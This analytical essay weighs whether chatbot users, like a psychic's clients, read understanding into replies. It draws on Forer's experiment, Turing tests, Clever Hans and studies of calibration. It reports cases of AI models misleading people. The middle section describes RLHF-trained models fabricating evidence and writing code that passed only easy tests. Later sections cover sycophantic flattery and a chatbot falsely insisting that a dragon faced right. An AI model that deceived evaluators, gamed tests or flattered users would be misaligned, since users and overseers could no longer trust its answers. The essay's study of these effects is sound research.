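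The students also rated the questionnaire, which had played no part in producing the sketches, and 38 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but Forer found no significant relation between the number they accepted and their rating of the questionnaire. Once the sketch had passed some minimum, how well it described the students hardly affected their opinion of the questionnaire that had supposedly produced it.

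This result best supports Bjarnason's argument. A chatbot user who goes from "this reply suits me" to "this system understands me" is making the same inference from a text to its source.

### Exchanging the replies

Forer also argued that a client's agreement is useless as evidence if the description fits everybody, so a method has to produce descriptions that tell people apart. Psychologists had tested this by asking judges to match anonymous descriptions with the right people. According to Forer, trained clinicians had done fairly well in these studies, but the results did not support the graphologists.

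An easy way to run the test is to swap two people's readings without telling them. In Forer's class this would have changed nothing. Bjarnason quotes an astrologer who ran a similar test by accident. A client was delighted with a horoscope that the astrologer later realized he had cast completely wrong, and the astrologer began to see that his success had nothing to do with astrology.

Suppose two programmers ask a chatbot for help. One has a loop that crashes because it runs one step past the end of a list, and the chatbot's fix is to change `range(len(items) + 1)` to `range(len(items))`. The other has a web page button that doesn't respond to clicks because an invisible layer covers it, and the chatbot's fix is to move the button to the front. If we swapped the replies, subjective validation could not make them fit, because the first programmer has no button to move and the second has no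 loop to change.

Bjarnason would call both replies "statistically generic", because the model produced a likely continuation of each prompt. But training raises P(reply | prompt), the probability of a reply given a particular prompt, and a likely reply to one prompt can be absurd after almost any other. For example, "Madrid" is the wrong answer to a question about any country's capital except Spain's. Forer's statements are generic in a different sense, because they fit nearly everyone, whatever that person has said or asked. The psychic's trick depends on this property, which doesn't follow from the way language models work.

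He answers that the training data is so large that the model has a response, or a variation on one, for almost anything. That may be true, but a psychic has no such stock of responses. A system that holds the right repair for each of a million faults, and can find it from a clumsy description, is like a reference library with a very good librarian. People can fairly disagree about whether to call that intelligence, but the user isn't imagining the repair. The comparison with a random number generator is weaker, because random answers, like those of Garfinkel's counselor, can be swapped freely.

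The exchange test shows only that a reply depends on the question, not that the reply is right. The quotations ChatGPT attributed to Amanda Guinzburg's essays would have made no sense to another user, but ChatGPT had invented them.

### What human ratings reward

Bjarnason's essay also makes a claim that researchers can test without settling what intelligence is. Because raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, he expects them to judge it by its tone and sentence structure. Training on their ratings would then teach the model to sound accurate. He infers that this training optimizes chatbots to produce the kind of validation statements psychics use.

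*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. It used two models that were small even for 2024. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without being told which was which. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The researchers checked these judgments against an answer key for the reading task and a full set of software tests for the programs.

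Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The clearest effect was that evaluators approved wrong outputs much more often after the training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
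| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these setups, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The programming result is less direct because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on. They instead rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, since people in a pilot study had checked code in much the same way.

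These results support the evidential claim, at least for evaluators in a hurry, because approval rose without any improvement in performance. The evaluators' impressions still had some value, since their verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

But the misleading outputs were full of details that people could check, which psychics avoid. They succeeded because checking takes time. Both versions of the reading model produced made-up evidence, and this evidence became more relevant and persuasive after the training. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people had time to write and failed harder ones.

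When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs instead, performance improved and the models misled people far less often. So the earlier models had misled people because of what their training rewarded. Developers now train models partly on problems with checkable answers, so the 2024 percentages are a poor guide to how misleading current chatbots are.

### Flattery

Flattery is closer to what psychics do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than replies without the sycophancy, in both hypothetical and live conversations. They also rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher, and had more confidence in the sycophantic model's capability. This last finding helps Bjarnason's case most, because it shows that a pleasing manner can raise a user's estimate of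 a system, even though agreeing with people takes very little capability.

However, more flattery does not always please people more. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies about personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants' ratings rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. The main exception was conflicts about personal relationships, where the most sycophantic replies regained some perceived warmth. If ordinary raters react the same way, training on their ratings should produce a chatbot that is fairly agreeable but not groveling.

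A psychic who has researched a client uses the information to seem more in tune with them. Information about a user has a more mixed effect on chatbots. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalized and ordinary replies from nine models. In most of them, personalization increased emotional validation and hedging. But eight of the nine also became less likely to accept the user's framing of a problem, whereas a psychic has good reason to accept it.

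### Generic predictions with an AI label

No published experiment appears to have counted Forer's kind of statement in ordinary chatbot replies, or to have swapped real replies between users. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) came closest. In that study, 238 people filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played an investment game with virtual money. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on personality psychology and one on an AI model's analysis. The researchers had prepared all the predictions beforehand. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse.

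The researchers' statistical model estimated the perceived validity of the favorable AI prediction at about 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favorable ones, so the unfavorable AI prediction scored about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis based on the same participants, found that people also considered the favorable canned predictions more personalized, reliable and useful than the unfavorable ones.

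People with a better opinion of AI found the AI predictions more valid, as we would expect from Bjarnason's first two stages. So did people with stronger paranormal beliefs. Bjarnason also thinks that people who pride themselves on their intelligence are easier to fool. Lee and colleagues didn't measure that pride, but they found no clear relation between analytic thinking and belief in the predictions.

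The experiment tested the effect of putting an AI label on a fixed text. Nobody received a real prediction, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one. *Tailored to you* (2026) makes part of that comparison. Participants had repeated conversations with a chatbot about relationships, a topic well suited to cold reading. Some used versions that personalized their replies using a memory or a survey, and others used a version that did not. Participants rated the personalized versions 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher on personalization than the ordinary one. If the sense of a personal reply came entirely from the users, the ordinary version should have been rated just as high.

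Some people use chatbots for fortune-telling. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined Chinese social media posts about the practice. Many of the users who gave a clear opinion called the chatbot DeepSeek highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The researchers attribute this largely to Forer's effect and confirmation bias, and add that people are keener to post about an astonishing hit than a dull miss. This selective posting helps the chatbot seem accurate, much as a client's selective memory helps a psychic who makes many guesses. But in the interviews for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), many users complained that the readings were vague, and users were aware that the model tended to cater to their expectations.

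The analogy with psychics is useful for fortune-telling, descriptions of a user's character, and long conversations about a user's feelings or pet theories, where the user is often the only judge and a reply that feels right counts as a success. It also covers the praise that surrounds many practical answers. It works badly for programming, arithmetic or finding a summer camp, where a reply can fail even if it feels right to the user. It works worst for machine-checked proofs, because software checks whether each step is valid.

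### A blade and a dragon

*A psychic's con*, a December 2025 post on the Freethought Blogs site *stderr*, replies to Bjarnason with an example from blade polishing. The blogger was polishing a short blade of tamahagane, a traditional Japanese steel, and the surface looked bad after he moved from a 1,000-grit abrasive to a 5,000-grit one. He asked ChatGPT, which told him that tamahagane needs very different stones from those used on L6, the steel he had learned on. It also listed suitable products of around 5,000 grit, from a $3,000 natural stone to affordable synthetic ones. Later the hamon, the visible pattern along the hardened edge, stood out vividly.

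The advice about stones was specific and would be useless to someone with a different problem, which refutes the claim that every chatbot reply is a cold reading. The rest of the blogger's evidence is weaker. He says that a human teacher agreed with the advice the next day, but the teacher's reply, "that is right", suggests that the teacher had just heard ChatGPT's answer. When the blogger reported the bright hamon, ChatGPT replied that this was supposed to happen around now. He treats this as a sign of expert guidance, but ChatGPT said it only after he had described the result, much like the psychic's "That's what I thought" about the piano. A prediction the day before would have been better evidence. He also called ChatGPT's verdict on his character "brutal" and "true", which is the sort of confirmation Forer's students gave.

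The blade is better evidence than his opinion of ChatGPT, because a hamon either shows or doesn't. But he had polished blades before, and he didn't finish a second one without the advice for comparison. One case also can't show how often such advice is good, or whether ChatGPT worked out the answer or reproduced it from something a polisher had written.

A commenter under the same post, who had studied cold reading and used it to convince acquaintances of psychic abilities, had a worse experience. On two occasions, the acquaintances refused to believe the commenter's later explanation of how it was done. The commenter asked the chatbot for a picture of a witch on a dragon flying to the right. The chatbot produced a dragon facing left and, when asked, affirmed in bold type that it faced right. It answered correctly only when the commenter asked which edge of the picture a line from the dragon's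 eye through its snout would meet. It also told the commenter "You're asking the right question" and said the commenter's frustration was justified.

Those reassurances would suit almost any annoyed customer, and a psychic could use them unchanged. But the statement about the dragon was specific, and the commenter could see from the picture that it was false.

In a May 2026 post, Bjarnason reaffirms his view of the technology and writes that only his opinion of the software industry has hardened. He does not mention psychics there, so he repeats his judgment of the tools but not his theory of why people admire them. The only tools he considers usable are speech-recognition models that transcribe recordings, and he excludes OpenAI's Whisper because it makes things up. He says the other transcription models need a lot of editing but still save substantial work. He is judging from personal experience,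 which he elsewhere calls a poor way to judge chatbots, but a transcript is easier to judge than most chatbot advice because anyone can compare it with the recording.

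## How much do users over-attribute, and do they also under-attribute?

A questionnaire measures only what users credit a system with. To show that users over-attribute, researchers also need an independent measure of what the system has. For accuracy, they have an answer key, and in a Turing test, they know which participant is the machine. There is no agreed measure of understanding, so a survey can measure how many people believe that a chatbot understands them but not whether they are mistaken. *AI models as consciousness attributors* makes the same point about consciousness, since the cues that influence people's judgments need not track whatever would make a system conscious.

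### Minds and mental states

In mid-2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience, on a scale from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly so). Two thirds chose a number above 1. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, people who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Frequent use may lead people to attribute consciousness to chatbots, or people who already do so may use them more.

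The ratings don't fully support that headline. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked another 410 American adults the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 43% chose 1. The mean rating was 21.5 but the median was 6, so half the sample sat at or very near the bottom of the scale. Someone who answers 6 probably means they would not quite rule out consciousness. Specialists disagree about whether current systems could be conscious, so that answer is not obviously an error.

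The same participants rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Their ratings averaged 59 for the ten states connected with intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and 12 for the ten connected with experience, such as fear, hope and pleasure. Most of them evidently saw ChatGPT as something fairly clever that feels very little, rather than as a person.

They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first choices. When the advice conflicted with their first choice, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who had rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. Higher ratings for consciousness did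 not go with more switching, and higher ratings for experience went with slightly less.

It is hard to say whether switching 58% of the time was too often. Given the advice participants received, switching neither helped nor hurt. But they thought ChatGPT was answering, and the real ChatGPT of 2024 would almost certainly have known that Germany has more people than Colombia. It made sense for anyone who believed what the researchers had told them to switch nearly every time.

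People also use mental words more loosely than questionnaire designers assume. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. Similarly, a driver can say that the satnav thinks the car is in the river without believing that satnavs have thoughts. People may talk this way partly because it is useful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that treating a chatbot as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals is a good way to predict its replies.

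Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the impression of a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may still be correct. They also discuss the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives with a language model. How long the impression lasts can't show whether the systems really differ or whether, as Freire and colleagues suggest in reply, better performance simply strengthens the ELIZA effect.

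### What people expect to find

Even without a measure of understanding, researchers can test how users' beliefs affect their judgments of a system by keeping the system the same and changing what users believe about it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, did this with 310 people who talked to a mental-health chatbot. They told some participants that the chatbot had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. People who thought it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

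The effect was stronger with a language model than with a simpler program. This is some evidence against the idea that users merely project what they expect, since the simpler program should have left more room for projection. The researchers saw signs of a feedback loop, in which users' expectations shape what they write and the model's replies then confirm those expectations. If so, the people who expected kindness probably received kinder replies, and part of the difference they reported was in the text itself.

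In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs about language models in general. They recruited 470 American adults without specialist computing knowledge and randomly assigned each to watch one of three short videos or none. All three videos gave the same account of how models learn from data, but one presented the models as machines, another as tools and the third as companions. Participants then rated how fully language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

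The companion video raised these ratings. The machine and tool videos did not change them, though they affected other attitudes, such as trust. A follow-up nine months later with 604 people gave the same result. When participants in the follow-up used a model to look up facts, those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses.

The higher ratings can't have come from new evidence about what a model can do, because five minutes of friendly narration contain none. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. But the experiment does not show whether the companion group rated models too high or everyone else rated them too low.

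*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on expectation that had a known right answer, though it did not involve chatbots. Researchers sent people through a virtual-reality forest, which was always empty, to look out for other beings. They told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 5% and others that it was 95%. People reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but what researchers had told them to expect had the largest effect.

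Reinecke and colleagues think that public debate about AI is now in a similar mist. They mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. One of his questions to LaMDA assumed that it would like more people at Google to know this. The comparison is fair but limited, because the forest was empty and people could only make the mistake of detecting someone who wasn't there. If the researchers had hidden a figure among the trees on half the walks, the people who expected nobody might have walked past it.

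### Confidence and correctness

The strongest evidence of over-attribution concerns accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 US residents. Each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some got multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

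The researchers also recorded probabilities from the model that users do not normally see, and treated them as the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the network gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". They then scored the users' confidence and the model's confidence in two ways.

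The first measure, calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by confidence. For each group m, with nₘ answers, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and it averages these gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

If a user assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the calibration error is 0.30. The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A user who assigned 60% to all 100 answers would have no calibration error but could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

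Overconfidence of this kind supports the weak claim, while difficulty telling correct answers from incorrect ones supports the evidential claim. Steyvers and colleagues found both. Users were mostly overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, and their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, against 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The users' impressions were therefore only weak evidence of whether an answer was correct.

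In this experiment, the models' own confidence contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations did not convey it to readers. This contrasts with the illusion theory, in which readers find more in the text than the model put there.

The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A user who correctly believed that chatbots do better on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident here. This problem affects the finding about discrimination much less, because AUC does not depend on the share of answers that are right.

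A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Each opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and the briefest kind, which gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, had about nine. Users were more confident when explanations sounded more certain. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest kind, a difference too small to be meaningful.

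Most participants knew little about the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A physicist might have learned more than they did from a long explanation of a collision between two carts.

When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, users' calibration and discrimination both improved. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest ones. Users who accept a model's stated confidence will tend to make the same errors.

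### From one success to the next task

When users see a chatbot do one thing well, they usually go on to decide what else to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

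For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They saw no connection between, say, a physics problem and a question about Japanese literature. When they did change their estimate, they did so in consistent ways, and a small language model could learn to predict which pairs would lead to a change.

Vafa and colleagues show how sensible inferences can make a better model worse in practice. A model's usual test score is its average over a fixed set of questions. Its score in use is

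Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where f is the model, t is 1 if its answer to question x is right and 0 if not, and h is the share of use that people give to question x once they have formed a view of that model. Take their example of two models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose users work out the first model's limits and give it 100 arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. They conclude that the second model is good at mathematics and give it 100 questions of each kind. It gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%, although it can do everything the other model can and more.

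The users in this example applied a rule that works well for people, without imagining a mind in the machine. They assumed that whoever can do a harder task can do an easier one, as anyone who can do multivariable calculus can do the single-variable kind. The same rule can lead to under-attribution. Someone who has watched a chatbot get the direction of a dragon wrong may not think to ask it to find a bug in a program.

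Vafa and colleagues combined their predictions of human judgment with the results of real models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a few good answers had made people too confident. The researchers calculated this from predicted choices and did not observe anyone delegating real work. The size of the effect depends on how uneven a model's abilities are, so it may differ for models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

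### Taking a machine for a person

In the Turing test as Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, an interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 284 participants, either students in San Diego or people paid to take part online. In a later experiment, they ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 online participants. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so random guessing would give 50%.

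| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with these instructions, though they can hardly have doubled its intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

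Many of the interrogators who contributed to ELIZA's 23% chose it because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, which ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, was not. They had not found understanding in its replies, so the ELIZA effect does not explain their choice, although other interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive.

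An earlier experiment makes it even harder to read such scores as a measure of intelligence. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators talked to one witness at a time and took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time, but the best version of GPT-3.5 only 20% of the time. They recognized real humans as human in just 66% of cases. Judges were already mistaking people for machines at a 2003 contest, where at least one judge rated each of the two human participants as definitely a machine. In Jones and Bergen's games, every interrogator who picked the machine as the human also rejected a real person.

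How often people are fooled depends on the format. In *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players of an online game had two-minute chats with a human or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a bot. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, although the researchers, who were in Finland, had expected the language and local culture to give the machine away. The sample is small enough that the result is also consistent with judges who are usually right about two-thirds of the time. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

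Likewise, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would spot the machine in Jones and Bergen's games.

### The same words under an AI label

A label can also lower people's opinion of a text. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers told some readers that a poem was by a human, told others that it was by an AI, and told the rest nothing. Readers gave a poem lower ratings when they believed it was by an AI, whether or not it was. Those who were told nothing preferred the AI's poems.

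Whatever makes a poem good, readers who find the same lines less rhythmic under one label than under another are responding to something other than the lines. The unlabeled ratings may still have been too high, since people who rarely read poetry may like an easy poem better than a good one.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found a similar pattern with replies to people who had described their own experiences. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI. The lower rating may not be a mistake, because sympathy from a person shows that somebody took the trouble to listen, and it is reasonable to care about that. The value of a proof or a weather forecast doesn't depend on its author in this way.

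People may also be less forgiving of machines. *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* cites earlier work in which people gave more weight to errors by artificial partners than by human ones. But Lee and colleagues found that canned predictions about investing were more convincing when attributed to an AI model than to astrology. Whether an AI label helps or hurts seems to depend on the task and on what people compare the AI with.

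### Changing the standard

Some under-attribution comes from slogans. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" alongside "proto-agents" as phrases that mistake one real feature of the systems for the whole. Lin found the dismissive kind in the rules of the scientific publishers SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which say that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, and would ask instead which tasks are at issue and how reliably a given system performs them. Researchers can measure that reliability, but they can't test the publishers' claim until someone specifies what would count against it.

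People may also change their standard for intelligence as machines improve. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in AI research, known as the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as evidence of intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. People had long treated it as a test of the intellect, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves.

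The Turing test also seems to have lost credibility as evidence of intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models now regularly pass it in informal play, but that hardly any researchers take this to show real intelligence. According to the paper, this is because fluent, appropriate text used to be a scarce sign of thinking and no longer is.

Changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess by searching, without most of the abilities a human champion has, so chess turned out to be a worse test than people had thought. Critics who warned that human judges are too easy to fool, long before any machine passed the Turing test, weren't changing their standard after the fact, and ELIZA's scores support their warning. It is suspicious when someone accepts a test until a machine passes it, then rejects it without having learned anything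 new about what the test requires. Critics can avoid this suspicion by saying in advance what result would count as intelligence.

### Forecasts

Forecasts about AI can be judged by a fixed standard, because each turns out right or wrong when its date arrives. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

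Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

Of these two misses, only the one on FrontierMath bears directly on intelligence. Its problems have definite answers, so a high score does not depend on how favorably anyone views the model. Revenue measures what people will pay, and people also pay for psychic readings. But both misses were in forecasts of progress, so a person could have judged the models of early 2025 quite accurately and still have been wrong about how fast their successors would improve. A user who trusts today's chatbot too much can still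 underestimate next year's.

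## How much of a good result does the user supply?

A critic can accept that some of a chatbot's answers are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, and still give the credit to the user. On this view, users steer the model with hints, pick the best of several answers, fix its mistakes, and then describe the result as the model's work. This differs from subjective validation, which makes a vague answer feel right, because here the answer may really be right and the mistake is about who found it.

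The dragon conversation is a small example of a user supplying part of a good result. The chatbot finally gave the dragon's direction correctly after a question from the commenter, who could see the dragon and knew where the question would lead. Someone who read only the last exchange would have thought the chatbot could tell left from right.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced the same problem with a horse called Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed Hans to German audiences. The horse seemed to read, spell, do arithmetic and know the calendar, usually answering by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged no admission, and an official commission reported in September 1904 that it had found no tricks.

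In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. He tested Hans on each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not, alternating the two so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse. To test addition when neither man knew the answer, the horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both.

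| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a given word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans also had to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he got 50 of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view, and 2 of 35 when the questioner was certainly out of view.

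Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst made the same movements when he questioned Hans, and onlookers who did not know about them never noticed, however closely they watched. Hans did just as well when Pfungst asked no question at all.

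Von Osten had run his own experiments to test his belief that Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left the sound a way through, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated both kinds of test and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly even when the sound was supposedly blocked, which astonished von Osten. In von Osten's failed tests Hans had always tapped too many times, as he would if von Osten expected failure and gave the signal late. Von Osten was honest, but his own expectations had produced the results that confirmed his false theory.

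Hans had an unusual ability, since hardly any person could see those movements. But when given a sum, he only tapped until he saw the signal to stop, and that signal determined the answer.

### Hints and corrections

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that when people prompt a model repeatedly until its answer is right, the model is only guessing. He says the person knows which solutions are right and steers the model toward them, often without meaning to, so the credit "falls squarely on the human in the loop". To judge such a case, he asks whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again.

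How much credit a chatbot deserves for a good result depends heavily on what the user's prompts add. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, and the chatbot's version crashes when the list is empty. Three different replies may all lead to the same correct function. "Try again" gives the chatbot very little information. "What if the list is empty?" points to the fault. "Return `None` when the list is empty" supplies the repair itself.

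How much a simple "no" helps also depends on how many answers are possible. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that a very simple program can solve any multiple-choice question if someone tells it whenever it is wrong, because it only has to avoid repeating an answer. With four options, three rejections leave only the right one. Hans was in much the same position, since he went through the numbers in order until somebody stopped him. But when a chatbot writes fifty lines of code, each rejection rules out only one of an astronomical number of possible programs, so a system that contributed only persistence would never reach a working one.

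Researchers can measure the effect of hints on a model much as Pfungst did with Hans. *Check My Work?* (2025) uses 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers. In the control condition, the user just asks for the right answer. In other conditions, the user first suggests an option, for instance by asking whether it is the right one. A program marks the replies. If accuracy rises when the user suggests the right option and falls when the user suggests a wrong one, the difference is the user's contribution.

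Kambhampati also thinks people repair models' plans without noticing. A model can produce a sensible general plan for a wedding, and readers may assume someone could follow it as written. The hard part of planning is making the steps fit together. If the florist needs the hall two hours before it opens, a person will usually spot the conflict and rearrange the day. Kambhampati writes that several papers credited models with planning when people had resolved such conflicts for them, or when the test problems had no serious conflicts.

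### Choosing among several answers

Users can contribute a great deal without giving any hints, by choosing among a model's answers. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right one time in five, and its attempts are independent. A user who sees five attempts and can recognize a right answer will find one about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% for a user who can't and picks at random.

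The check adds 47 percentage points, so about 70% of this user's successes depend on it. But if the user could not have found the answer alone, all of the successes depend on the model. The two shares add up to more than 100% because most of the successes needed both the model and the check.

Comparing the model with random guessing shows more clearly what the model adds. Suppose the answer is a four-digit code. Five random codes will include the right one about 0.05% of the time, and even with a perfect check the user would need roughly 11,000 random codes to have a 67% chance of finding it. The model reached 67% in five attempts, with an equally good check by the user.

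Discarding bad answers distorts the user's opinion of the model. The user may remember that the model solved two problems out of three, though only one in five of its answers was right. Anyone who sees only the answers the user kept will get an even better impression.

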